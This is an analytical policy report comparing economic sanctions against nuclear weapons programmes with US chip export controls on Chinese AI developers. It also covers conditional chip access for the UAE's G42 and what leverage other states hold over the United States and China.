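South Korea and Taiwan depended heavily on the United States before 1976 and started nuclear weapons programmes anyway. Solingen's account left open why governments with so much to lose would take that risk. Governments can take such risks when nobody has made it clear that the loss will follow.

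Once imposed, American sanctions ended a nuclear programme in only 3 of 22 cases (14 per cent), according to Miller's 2018 book *Stopping the Bomb*, which is reviewed in *Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019). The failures include South Africa, Pakistan and North Korea. The selection effect would produce such a low rate, because the states most afraid of American sanctions had never started a programme and so are not among the 22 cases.

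Imposed sanctions can still work if they surprise the target. Matthew Fuhrmann, one of the reviewers, describes two kinds of surprise. South Korea and Taiwan underestimated the chance of a penalty because they had begun their programmes before Congress acted. Iraq and, for a time, Iran had prepared for American sanctions and backed down when they met much broader international ones.

Miller's results are less clearly about trade than they first appear. *Nuclear, Biological, Chemical, and Missile Proliferation Sanctions*, a Congressional Research Service overview of American law, explains that the earlier legislation required the government to cut off foreign aid and mentioned other sanctions only as a possibility. Congress first wrote explicit rules for trade sanctions in 1990, and those concerned missiles. So in the years when dependent states no longer began nuclear programmes, the automatic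 penalty for beginning one was a loss of aid. A rich country that received no aid would have had to guess what other penalties Washington might impose.

### What other statistical studies found

In *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (2004), Sonali Singh and Christopher Way found that states were more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons if they were less integrated into the world economy, faced more external threats and lacked a great power's protection. Economic development also mattered, because it gives a state the means to build a bomb.

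*Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2007), by Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke, separates the decision to start a nuclear weapons programme from the later acquisition of a weapon. Security concerns and technological capability help to explain which states start a programme, while security, economic capacity and domestic politics help to explain which acquire a weapon. Exposure to trade is not among the main causes Jo and Gartzke report.

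Such disagreement is common in research with so few cases. Mark Bell's *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2016) tested many of the variables that scholars had proposed. Bell checked whether each result held when he changed the other variables in the model, and whether models fitted to one part of the historical record could predict the rest. Many of the usual explanations did poorly on these tests.

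His results should lower confidence in any single correlation, including the one between trade and restraint. Miller's argument is less vulnerable than most because it predicts a change at a specific time among a specific group of states. But its evidence about which states still start programmes after 1980 comes entirely from Iran and Iraq. Both had few ties to the United States, but they were also at war with each other from 1980 to 1988, so a theory based on security alone would have predicted the same two countries.

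Syria, a later case, also fits both explanations. It had few American ties and a nuclear-armed enemy in Israel, and it was building a secret reactor until Israel bombed the site in 2007.

The direction of causation is also uncertain. A leader who has already decided to build a bomb may cut foreign ties to prepare for sanctions, as some governments did between the world wars. Hostility to the outside world could also lead a government both to avoid trade and to want a bomb. In either case, closed economies would pursue nuclear weapons more often than open ones, even if concern for trade had never stopped a government from seeking them.

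### Fear of losing trade or fear of losing protection

The states that depended most on American trade and aid often depended on American troops too. If South Korea had built a bomb, it could have lost export markets and also the American troops who helped deter a North Korean invasion. If Park gave way mainly because he feared losing that protection, his decision is little evidence that economic penalties work. Miller's measure includes trade, aid and troops, so it can show that dependence restrained states, but not which kind of dependence did.

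Solingen replies that superpower protection has been neither necessary nor sufficient for nuclear restraint. North Korea, Iraq, Pakistan, Britain and France pursued nuclear weapons despite superpower commitments. Egypt, Libya, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil gave up their nuclear ambitions without a superpower's guarantee.

She also argues that alliances were part of an economic strategy. Japan relied on American protection so it could concentrate on growth and avoid the cost of a large military. It made its main nuclear decisions in the 1970s, when the alliance was at its weakest and President Nixon and other American officials were signalling that they might tolerate a Japanese bomb. If only American protection and pressure had held Japan back, it would have been most likely to build a bomb then.

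Solingen accepts that Japan had several reasons to stay non-nuclear, including strong public opposition, and that each was sufficient, so its restraint cannot be attributed to any one of them. She calls South Korea, Taiwan and Japan easy cases for the theory that alliances explain nuclear restraint. Her examples show that alliance protection cannot explain every case, but not that trade caused restraint where a state was protected by an ally and also had trade to lose.

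A threat to withdraw protection can also backfire, because a state that expects to be alone has more reason to build a bomb. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer of Miller's book, suggests that Taiwan may have believed American threats but continued its nuclear program because it feared the United States would abandon it regardless. If so, the problem was a lack of assurance, which a stronger threat would not have solved.

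More broadly, Macdonald argues that Miller has much better evidence about American decisions than about how the targets reasoned, and that he often infers a threat's credibility from the target's compliance. Miller agrees that more documents from inside the target governments would have improved the book, and blames language barriers and the shortage of declassified records. The gap is serious because minutes in which ministers weighed lost exports against a bomb would be better evidence that economic exposure restrained them than any correlation.

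### Other changes in the 1970s

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, took effect in 1970, the same decade as the American sanctions laws. Fuhrmann worries that the treaty may explain some of the effect that Miller attributes to the laws, since the two were in force over almost the same period.

Miller persuasively replies that Libya, Pakistan, South Korea and South Africa all started programmes between 1970 and 1976, when the treaty was already in place but before the sanctions laws existed. Several of the most worrying countries also did not ratify the treaty at first. When he includes ratification in his statistical model, both the treaty and dependence on the United States reduce the odds that a country pursues nuclear weapons. The treaty may still have made sanctions easier to justify by defining what counted as a violation.

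In the mid-1970s, the main exporters of nuclear technology also formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group to restrict sensitive sales. If a state gave up because it could no longer buy a plant for making bomb material, it was denied the technology rather than restrained by its exposure to trade and sanctions.

Miller doubts that these controls explain the pattern, because they applied to buyers generally, yet new programmes ended only among states aligned with the United States. His own evidence partly weakens this objection. Before 1980, America's European allies sold enrichment or reprocessing technology, which can produce bomb material, to countries including Taiwan, Pakistan, Iraq and Brazil. He finds no clear case of a European government sponsoring such a transfer after 1980. A state expecting to buy openly from France or West Germany may have lost more from this change than one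 already used to smuggling. The controls could therefore have contributed, alongside fear of sanctions, to the decline in new programmes among US-aligned states.

The Soviet Union also helped stop the spread of nuclear weapons. In his review, Andrew Coe argues that the superpowers cooperated to stop other states from building bombs because, if either had let its friends build them, the other would have done the same and both would have lost influence over their allies. Miller disputes parts of this history, especially how much France's bomb influenced American policy. If Coe is right, American sanctions worked in unusually favourable conditions, because the Soviet Union was also discouraging its allies and was not offering an alternative source of nuclear weapons technology.

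The United States applied its rules unevenly. Jayita Sarkar, the fourth reviewer, points out that the Carter administration used waivers to keep supplying India with nuclear fuel after Congress tightened the law in 1978. Carter and then Reagan set aside their objections to Pakistan's nuclear programme because they needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Sarkar also doubts that the United States could put much pressure on its allies in the 1970s, when it was in economic difficulty. Miller answers that US pressure stopped the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes and changed French and West German export policy.

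Pakistan is the more worrying example for anyone who wants to rely on the threat of sanctions. The law was in force and Pakistan's violation was serious, but the United States needed its cooperation on something more urgent. A state that expects to be useful to the United States in the next crisis may reasonably expect to be exempted from sanctions.

Highsmith (2023), in *Would the U.S. Sanction Allies Seeking the Bomb?*, notes that the United States has not had to sanction any partner government for pursuing nuclear weapons since the Indian and Pakistani tests of 1998. The threat of sanctions may have deterred these governments, or they may have been content with American protection and not wanted a bomb. Highsmith reports that growing regional dangers have revived discussion of the subject, so a clearer test of the threat may come.

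### When the target does not believe in relief

Sanctions give a state that already has a nuclear programme a reason to stop only if it expects stopping to end them. Suppose sanctions do a government 10 units of harm, and it values its programme at 6. It will give up the programme if it is certain of relief, but not if it sees only a 50 per cent chance that relief will come and last, because the expected benefit of giving up is then only 5. Either harsher sanctions or a more believable promise of relief could change its decision.

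American sanctions alone had little effect on Iran for decades. In the late 2000s the United States assembled a coalition that included China, Russia and the European Union. The resulting sanctions forced Iran to the negotiating table in 2012, according to an analysis in Lawfare. In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in exchange for sanctions relief. Miller adds that positive inducements also mattered.

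The United States left the Iran nuclear agreement in 2018 and restored its sanctions, although international inspectors had reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Any government that now considers a similar bargain has to ask whether the next American president will honour it. Elizabeth Saunders, who introduced the discussion of Miller's book, thought the withdrawal showed how tempting it is for a president to abandon commitments made by the other party. Bell (2023) counts domestic political consensus among the foundations of American nonproliferation policy because it gave American deals long-term credibility. Without that consensus, the United States may have less to bargain with, even if it keeps all its power to punish.

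Libya's experience may have done similar damage. Muammar Gaddafi gave up his nuclear programme in 2003 and received relief from sanctions, but in 2011 NATO air strikes helped rebels overthrow him. North Korean officials have cited his fate as a reason to keep their weapons. A leader deciding whether to disarm cares about his survival as well as trade.

Miller (2019) suggests ways to make sanctions relief prompt and meaningful. Governments could offer export credits and guarantees to companies that return to the market, and tell them clearly which business is legal. Otherwise, companies may stay away for fear of breaking some remaining rule, and lifting sanctions would then bring little trade. He also suggests putting the nuclear issue ahead of other disputes, which may mean lifting some sanctions unrelated to it. A target that must also change its foreign policy and its treatment of dissidents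 before it gets any relief has little reason to make the nuclear concession first.

Even believable rewards can fail. Coe points out that France and Pakistan expected American benefits whether or not they stopped their nuclear programmes, so the offers gave them no reason to stop.

### What carries over to AI

The nuclear record suggests that economic threats work best before a programme begins, and against states that depend heavily on whoever makes them. Whether this applies to AI depends on how similar the two technologies are. Prominent critics of the comparison include Yasmin Afina and Patricia Lewis of Chatham House, a London research institute, whose *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (2023) responded to proposals for an AI version of the agency that inspects nuclear plants. They were criticising inspection rather than sanctions, which face difficulties of their own.

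For Solingen's argument, the most important difference between nuclear weapons and frontier AI is profit. A nuclear weapon brings in no revenue, so leaders who want growth have an economic reason to avoid it. Frontier AI is a commercial product that may raise growth, and outward-looking leaders may want it most. The exporters and investors who argued for restraint in South Korea and Taiwan could argue for speed in AI. Solingen's mechanism would still favour caution if foreign customers and governments reliably punished risky development, but the punishment would have to outweigh a large economic gain.

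Nuclear technology also has profitable civilian uses, which seem to help restrain states from building weapons. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, finds that states with nuclear power are no more likely than others to seek weapons. Their programmes attract monitoring and leave them more vulnerable to sanctions. A state can also give up nuclear weapons and keep its power stations. AI developers are similarly exposed through their commercial business, but it is harder for them to separate the dangerous technology from the profitable one, because the model a laboratory sells may be the same one that creates the danger.

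Nuclear sanctions could also be tied to definite acts, such as importing a reprocessing plant without accepting inspections, and a nuclear test is hard to deny. AI has no comparable agreement on what would count as a violation. A limit on the computing power used for training would be definite, but a developer might stay below it and still release something dangerous. A rule against inadequate safety testing would address the real concern more directly, but whether a developer had broken it would be much easier to dispute. With a vague rule, developers cannot be sure that caution will protect them from sanctions, and governments that would rather not impose sanctions can always find that nobody broke it.

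Taiwan's secret work shows that detection was a problem even with nuclear weapons. Inspectors at least had uranium and plutonium to look for, and making either in quantity requires large and unusual plants. A risky AI training run may look like any other from outside. Whoever threatens a penalty would therefore need access to the developer's records or staff, or a source inside the company like the one the CIA had in Taiwan's nuclear program.

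Frontier AI programmes also already exist. The successes Miller found were among states that never started a nuclear weapons programme, while imposed sanctions ended only 14 per cent of the 22 programmes they targeted. Demanding that an existing developer give up frontier AI altogether is more like trying to end one of those programmes than deterring a state from starting one. A threat aimed only at a new step, such as training a much more powerful model, could work better because the developer has not yet decided to take it.

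The nuclear sanctions that worked came mostly from the United States and restrained countries that relied on it. The largest obstacle to restraining AI development the same way is that the leading developers are themselves American. Miller's findings suggest that Washington could most easily restrain allies such as South Korea and Japan, but they are not the main developers of frontier AI. China has only one of the three ties in Miller's measure, since it trades extensively with the United States but receives neither American protection nor significant aid.

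Solingen applied her theory only to second-tier states that were still undecided about nuclear weapons. She wrote that security competition explains almost by itself the decisions of the first five nuclear powers, which included the United States, the Soviet Union and China. If American and Chinese leaders see frontier AI as those governments saw the bomb, the restraint of Taiwan or Argentina is a poor guide to what they will do.

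Coe's account of the superpowers may be a closer parallel for AI. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to keep nuclear weapons from other countries while they kept building their own. The United States and China could find a similar common interest in keeping the most dangerous AI systems from others. Economic pressure might then work well against everyone except the two countries applying it.

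## Have American chip controls restrained AI programmes abroad?

The United States has restricted China's access to advanced AI chips since October 2022, so there are now four years of evidence on how one kind of economic pressure affects frontier AI development. The controls have made development harder for Chinese laboratories, but it is less clear that they have made those laboratories more careful.

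### From chip sales to rented computing power

The first rules limited sales of advanced chips and of the equipment for making them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, tightened the rules in October 2023. It said the aim was to restrict China's ability to buy advanced computing chips and to make chips critical for military advantage. The 2023 rules also covered chips shipped to other countries for companies headquartered in China, some of which had been ordering through overseas affiliates.

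Chinese developers responded to the controls by renting chips abroad. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand began to appear regularly among the ten largest importers of AI chips, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). A company in Beijing could train a model on chips in Malaysia without any chip entering China. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that BIS had advised that its rules did not apply to such a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user.

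In December 2024 the Biden administration placed controls on high-bandwidth memory and added 140 organisations to the Entity List, according to Kelley Drye's *Commerce Department Strengthens Export Controls Through New Interim Rules* (2024). The Entity List names foreign companies and institutions that need a licence to receive American technology. The new rules aimed to delay China's advanced AI and impair its domestic chip industry, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs in *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules* (2024).

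Policy then tightened in some respects and loosened in others. In January 2025 BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for AI chips almost everywhere in the world. The Trump administration announced in May that it would not enforce the rule. BIS still warned foreign companies that they could be put on the Entity List if they trained models for Chinese firms that could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). In January 2026 the government began to consider licences for selling China the H200, a powerful Nvidia chip one generation behind the best. In May 2026 BIS confirmed that companies outside China with a Chinese parent still needed a licence for advanced chips, according to Mondaq's *Updates On Export Controls Impacting AI & Advanced Computing*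 (2026).

Renting chips through the cloud remained largely unrestricted until November 2026, when a scandal over Nvidia's links to Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, drew attention to the practice. BIS (2026) then announced a rule on remote access, "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale reads that unusual wording as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue the rule.

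### What the November 2026 rule requires

BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre worldwide that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Following a presidential order, the text uses "super intelligence" to mean ordinary AI.

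The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). That is the maximum output of about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to an estimate from TechCrunch cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). OpenAI had more than 2,000 times as much at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate, so the limit is very low for anyone trying to compete at the frontier.

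| Situation | Who needs a licence | When |
|---|---|---|
| New chips for a data centre that will supply Chinese companies above the threshold | The exporter, or whoever transfers the chips | Before the transfer, from 19 November 2026 |
| A data centre starts supplying Chinese companies above the threshold with chips it already has | The owner, operator or other party making the transfer | Before the change |
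| A data centre was already doing so before 19 November | The data centre | By 17 February 2027 |
| Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whoever the customers are | The exporter, unless the buyer belongs to an American company and the exporter files reports | Before the transfer |

The date for existing services comes from guidance that BIS issued on 1 December, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. BIS reviews applications case by case. An operator must have the licence by 17 February, and having applied is not enough, according to *BIS海外云算力限制的适用范围与边界* (2026), a guide to the rule's scope and limits by the Chinese law firm AnJie Broad.

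The firm also points out that the text leaves unclear how to count chips towards the threshold. If ten Chinese companies each rent 100 H100s from one data centre, each uses far fewer than 750 chips, but together they use 1,000. Until BIS clarifies this, the data centre cannot be sure whether it needs a licence.

On paper, the rule closes obvious loopholes. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that linked data centres count as one if they work as a single pool. Renting through a firm in a third country doesn't avoid the rule if that firm is training a model for a Chinese company. If a data centre cannot or will not provide enough information about its customers, the law presumes that the exporter knew the chips were for a restricted use. The main exemption is for recommender systems, which choose the products and posts that people see online.

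BIS also claims that some of these rentals were already illegal. In its view, the 2023 rule applied if a Chinese company bought the chips, even indirectly, or used more than half of a data centre's computing power. It advises companies that broke the rule to report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls such assertions "significant but contestable". BIS's position could also make the controls a weaker deterrent, because an operator that followed the government's earlier advice may now face penalties, and other companies may conclude that following the published rules won't protect them.

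### How much the controls have slowed Chinese developers

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that China gets nearly a quarter of its AI compute through remote access and another fifth from smuggled chips, the Hindustan Times reported in December 2026. By these estimates, more than two-fifths of China's AI compute comes through channels the United States is trying to close. The smuggling figure is bound to be rough because smugglers hide their shipments.

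If China lost all its remote access to data centres overseas and found no replacement, its supply of computing power would fall by about a quarter. Work that now takes the whole supply six months would take eight. Individual developers' losses would range from almost nothing to far more than a quarter, depending on how much they rely on those data centres.

| Developer | Reported or expected effect | Who said so |
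|---|---|---|
| Z.ai (also called Zhipu) | GLM-5.5, due in November 2026, is late and could slip into the first quarter of 2027 or beyond | Unnamed sources, to Reuters |
| Moonshot | Major releases, now about six months apart, could be more than a year apart if it loses all overseas computing power | A person familiar with its operations |
| Tencent | Training of its Hunyuan models will slow and updates will be late | Its president, Martin Lau, to analysts |
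| Alibaba | Its shortage of computing power could worsen over two years, and it will train more of its Qwen models on its own chips | Its chief executive, Eddie Wu |

The November rule probably did not cause all of Z.ai's delay. It came into force in the month GLM-5.5 was due, when most of the training should have been finished, and existing services may continue until February, though some data centres may have dropped Chinese customers early. American laboratories were also cracking down on distillation, in which a developer trains its model on the outputs of a more capable one. Anthropic said in September that it had disrupted unauthorised distillation by several Chinese developers, including Z.ai and Moonshot. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told VOA that losing distillation would affect some laboratories sooner than limits on remote computing would, because distillation helps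 them improve existing models between major releases. The computing limits would have a major effect on pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of building a new flagship model.

The Moonshot figure is a forecast of what would happen if the company lost all its overseas computing. If the time between releases depends only on computing power, an increase from six months to more than a year implies that Moonshot gets over half of its computing abroad. That fits the view of Paul Triolo, a consultant at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, that Moonshot and Alibaba rely on overseas data centres more than other Chinese developers do. The statements by Tencent and Alibaba are better evidence because senior executives made them publicly to investors and analysts. However, blaming Washington is also a convenient explanation for slow progress.

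The controls have had little effect on companies that only use AI. Jia Zijian, who runs an education technology firm, told AFP that few application developers train their own models, and that those who do can manage without the most powerful chips (*US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*, The Straits Times).

The Hindustan Times estimates that Chinese developers have for some time been only about six months behind the Americans. The British and American governments tested Kimi K3 in July and found a clear gap in one dangerous skill, but did not express that gap in months.

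A six-month gap after four years of controls could mean that the controls achieved little, or that the gap would have closed without them, because nobody can observe what Chinese laboratories would have built with unlimited Nvidia chips. The estimate was also made before the November rule had much effect. Chan expects the gap to widen in the near term, so the models of 2027 should be a better test. Those models may still understate the controls' effect, because Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are thought to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, and middlemen may find computing power to lease in countries such as Japan or Kazakhstan.

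### Z.ai and the missing reward for caution

These companies want to train larger models but expect to lack the chips, so none of these delays is restraint. In June 2026 Elon Musk predicted that a Chinese company would match Anthropic's Fable, then the most advanced American model available, in early 2027. Z.ai's Tang Jie replied that it "won't take that long".

Z.ai's history shows why the controls give a developer no reason to be careful. In May 2024 the company, then known as Zhipu, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. The signatories promised to publish, by the next summit in February 2025, how they would assess severe risks, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they had set. In January 2025 the United States put Zhipu on the Entity List, accusing it of helping to modernise China's armed forces through AI research.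 The company rejected the accusation.

The listing came a month before the deadline for publishing a safety plan, so it cannot have been a punishment for missing that deadline. The listing also gave the company no reason to write a plan, because a company listed for its links to the Chinese military is penalised however carefully it builds its models.

The Entity List can work as a conditional threat, because a listed company may ask BIS to remove it. But the company has to address the reason it was listed. Z.ai would have to show that it no longer helped the Chinese armed forces, whether or not it tested its models thoroughly before releasing them.

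There is no public evidence that the controls made Z.ai more cautious, because no public record links a safety measure that it adopted after January 2025 to its access to chips. The statements by Tencent and Alibaba about the November rule also concern schedules and hardware. Chinese developers do take some precautions, but China has its own safety rules, so even a real improvement might have nothing to do with the American controls.

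A chip shortage could make small laboratories less careful. According to the Hindustan Times, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai are unprofitable and must keep releasing models to raise money. "Without cash-generating businesses to fall back on, stalling out is an existential risk," said Ivan Su of the financial-services firm Morningstar. Safety tests take time and computing power, which are harder to spare when a company is short of chips and late with its next model. This is a reason to expect pressure to cut safety work, although there is no direct evidence that any of the four has done so.

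The United States did not reward safety when it relaxed the controls either. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier limits, and in July it allowed them again. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, linked the reversal to a deal over rare-earth magnets from China. The January 2026 rule on the H200 did set conditions, but none concerned the models that buyers would train on the chips. The exporter had to certify that American customers had enough supply, that production for China would not take factory capacity away from them, that the buyer had adequate security procedures and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chip's performance.

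The November rule targets dangerous uses of AI by foreign governments. BIS lists weapons of mass destruction, coordinated cyber-espionage, theft of algorithms and disinformation among its concerns. Denying computing power to a programme that intends such misuse may well reduce the danger. But it does not encourage a Chinese laboratory with no such intention to test its models better or to take more care about losing control of them.

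### The pressure on data centres and their hosts

The November rule does threaten some companies that can still choose whether to comply. A data centre in Malaysia already has the chips and could keep serving Chinese customers after February. If it does so without a licence, it faces "future export restrictions", and AnJie Broad thinks the penalties could include fines and a place on the Entity List. A data centre that turns a Chinese customer away for this reason is deterred by what it could lose, although the customer is simply being denied a service.

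BIS makes a similar threat to governments. It says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower standing in the export control system. Some of these penalties would affect trade well beyond chips. About a week before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister said that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use. The announcement came too early to be a response to the rule, but Malaysia's large data-centre industry depends on American chips, so the country had good reason to show Washington that it was paying attention.

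Nvidia is also exposed to the US government, which decides where it may sell. On 30 November the company announced that it had deployed technology to track the location of its chips, which makes them harder to smuggle.

Economic exposure may therefore be changing the behaviour of chip makers, data centres and the countries that host them. These threats are meant to make them keep computing power away from Chinese companies. The same method could in principle promote safety. For example, BIS could license a data centre on the condition that its large customers let outside experts test their models before release. A Chinese developer would then have a reason to agree to the tests, provided it believed that BIS would keep granting licences to those that did.

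### Buying time or ending dependence

Supporters of the controls can point to the difficulties of China's chip industry. SMIC, the state-backed foundry that makes Huawei's processors, has limited capacity and cannot make the most advanced chips, largely because it struggles to get high-end tools. CXMT, a Chinese memory company, has begun making HBM3, a generation of high-bandwidth memory that the leading South Korean suppliers first shipped in 2022. Only a fifth of the HBM3 it makes is usable. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output in 2026 will still be a small fraction of Nvidia's.

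Opponents of the controls argue that the restrictions have given Chinese companies a reason to buy domestic chips they would otherwise have avoided. Chinese developers long preferred Nvidia chips for training, even when they used Huawei chips to run finished models. DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship models on Huawei chips, and Alibaba says it is training the next generation of Qwen on its own chips. Bob Chen, a venture capitalist in Shanghai, told AFP that the restrictions had "made everyone more determined to switch to domestic replacement". Huawei had a fifth of the Chinese market for AI processors in 2025, about double its share two years earlier, according to Everbright Securities. The bank UBS thinks domestic manufacturers could supply nearly 90 per cent of the market in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025.

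Market share is a poor measure of self-sufficiency, however, because it rises when foreign sales fall. Suppose China buys 60 foreign processors and 40 domestic ones. If it later buys 5 foreign and 45 domestic, the domestic share rises from 40 to 90 per cent, but the total halves. The UBS forecast would show real independence only if total purchases grew too. Triolo calls 2027 "a critical year" for finding out whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance.

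Beijing was subsidising its chip industry and setting targets for domestic production years before October 2022, so the controls are not the only reason for China's effort. The controls probably did most to change the attitude of private companies, which had little interest in an inferior domestic chip while they could still buy Nvidia's.

After Washington agreed to consider sales of the H200, China in effect blocked imports of the chip to encourage companies to use domestic ones, so Chinese policy is responsible for part of the shortage in Chinese laboratories. A large number of H200s are said to be in storage in Hong Kong, and the Chinese government could let some in if the shortage became too severe.

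The block also shows that a state and its companies can differ in what they are willing to lose. Chinese laboratories rent Nvidia chips abroad and others smuggle them in, so demand clearly exists. But the government is prepared to accept slower AI development for a time to depend less on the United States. If Washington offered more H200s in return for safety measures, individual laboratories might be tempted, but Beijing has already turned down the same chips when they were offered without that condition.

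Both sides of this argument may be right about different periods. Chan expects the controls to widen the gap in the near term but later to make China's AI industry less vulnerable to foreign restrictions. On the UBS figures, foreign suppliers' share of the Chinese market would fall from 60 per cent to about 10 per cent in three years. A threat to cut off chips in 2028 would then affect about a sixth of the market share it could have affected in 2025. The United States is using its leverage to deny China chips, which will leave it with less for negotiating a future safety agreement.

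Whether the delay is worth those drawbacks depends on what happens in the meantime. A longer lead might allow American developers to slow down without being overtaken. The model by Roussel and colleagues gives this some support. In it, a state that is well ahead needs slightly less fear of catastrophe to pause than one in an even race, but a state that is far behind needs much more. If China's leaders reason in this way, controls that widen the gap give them more reason to cut corners on safety with the chips they have.

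### Conditional access in the Gulf

The United States has treated the United Arab Emirates differently, offering chips and investment in return for changes in behaviour. The main beneficiary is G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi with close ties to the ruling family. G42 had worked with Huawei and invested in Chinese technology companies, and American officials feared that China could obtain American technology through it.

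In late 2023 the Emirati AI company G42 said it would phase out Chinese hardware, and its investment fund then sold its stakes in Chinese companies, including ByteDance. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 and took a seat on its board. The two companies also gave the American and Emirati governments assurances about security and the responsible use of AI.

A larger agreement followed in May 2025, when President Trump visited Abu Dhabi. The two governments announced a data centre campus in the city with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. The Emirates promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large and powerful as those at home, on top of an earlier pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the American economy over ten years. The Emirates also agreed to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to protect the technology from diversion.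 In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy chips equivalent to up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300s, subject to security and reporting requirements.

| | What it gave or promised | What it received |
|---|---|---|
| G42 | An end to Chinese hardware and investments; a board seat for Microsoft; security and reporting duties | $1.5 billion from Microsoft; permission to buy up to 35,000 advanced chips or their equivalent |
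| United Arab Emirates | $1.4 trillion of investment in the United States; matching data centres there; closer security rules | A planned five-gigawatt campus and a route to American chips |

G42's case is much better evidence that exposure can change behaviour than anything in the Chinese record. The company was free to keep its Chinese partners but dropped them because it needed American technology and had no comparable supplier. It could see what Washington wanted, and it received the chips afterwards, although the authorisation took until November 2025. As with Taiwan's nuclear programme, the pressure worked on a partner that depended heavily on the United States. The Emirates also had far less to give up, since they lost little by leaving Huawei compared with what Nvidia and Microsoft could offer.

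The arrangement can also keep influencing G42, because Washington may still withdraw what it has granted. According to Holland & Knight, the November 2026 rule requires a licence for advanced chips going to the Emirates unless every party to the deal is on a list of preapproved entities. If Washington removed a company from that list, the company's later orders of these chips would need a licence.

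The conditions mainly concerned siding with the United States against China and investing in the United States. The public terms cover access to the chips at length but barely address how carefully anyone should develop a model. The assurances that Microsoft and G42 gave the US and UAE governments mentioned responsible AI, but G42 did not have to limit the capabilities of its models or let an outside body approve them before release.

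G42 signed the same Seoul safety commitments as Zhipu in May 2024 and published a framework for managing severe risks in February 2025. But the United States had listed Zhipu before that framework was due, and it rewarded G42 for steps unrelated to the framework. American policy treated the two companies differently because of their relationships with China.

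## Could other states make the United States or China stop?

The United States and China have the leading AI developers and are also the countries best able to impose and withstand sanctions. In the nuclear cases, economic pressure worked best when a large country applied it to a smaller, dependent one. Restraining American or Chinese AI this way would require one of the two to press the other, or smaller states to press a country that many of them rely on.

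The American economy is hard to hurt because of its size. In Hufbauer and colleagues' data, successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3 per cent of national product. The United States produces roughly $30 trillion a year, so equivalent sanctions would have to cost it about $1 trillion a year. All American exports of goods and services were worth about $3.2 trillion in 2024. Losing a market costs less than the sales it provided, because companies can sell some of the goods elsewhere, so a coalition that only refused American exports would have to refuse well over a third of them.

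### What others could withhold

A coalition would do better to withhold something its target needs and cannot replace quickly. The times in the table are rough estimates based mainly on production schedules, and they assume the target has no stockpile.

| What others could withhold | Who holds it | Effect on the United States | Effect on China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme ultraviolet lithography machines | Netherlands (ASML) | A year or more before chip output suffers, sooner if ASML also stopped servicing machines | None, since the Dutch government has never let ASML sell them to China |
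| Advanced chip fabrication | Taiwan (TSMC); South Korea (Samsung) | New AI chips run short after about four months, though TSMC's plants in Arizona would soften the loss | Small, since American rules already keep TSMC from making advanced AI chips for China |
| High-bandwidth memory | South Korea (SK Hynix, Samsung) | Weeks to months, with the American company Micron replacing only part of the supply | Small, since the United States restricted these sales in 2024 |
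| Rare earths and magnets | China | Some factories stop within two months | Not applicable |
| European customers | European Union | Sales stop on the day of a ban | Sales stop, but anyone can still download the models that Chinese developers give away |

Middle powers (states other than the United States and China with economic or diplomatic weight) have already used most of their leverage over China. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea already withhold their best technology from China, largely at Washington's urging, so they can't threaten to withhold it again. They could still threaten the United States, but all three rely on American protection. Washington could also retaliate against their suppliers. The Dutch company ASML's most advanced machines use a light source that it makes in San Diego, and Taiwan's TSMC and the Korean memory makers use American equipment and design software.

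None of these measures would stop AI development immediately, because the chips already in data centres would keep running. A laboratory that expected to reach its goal within a year could keep working towards it with those chips.

### China's rare-earth controls

China can hurt American industry faster than any other state can. It refines about 90% of the world's rare earths, metals used in the strong magnets in car motors, missiles and hard drives. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven of them, and in May a magnet shortage led Ford to close a car factory in Chicago for a week.

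A larger confrontation followed that autumn. On 29 September the United States extended the Entity List's restrictions to all companies at least half owned by listed firms, including thousands of Chinese subsidiaries. On 9 October China added five more metals to its controls. It also claimed authority over goods made abroad if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1 per cent of their value. Exports for use in the most advanced chips, or in AI with potential military uses, would need case-by-case approval. President Trump threatened an extra 100 per cent tariff on Chinese goods.

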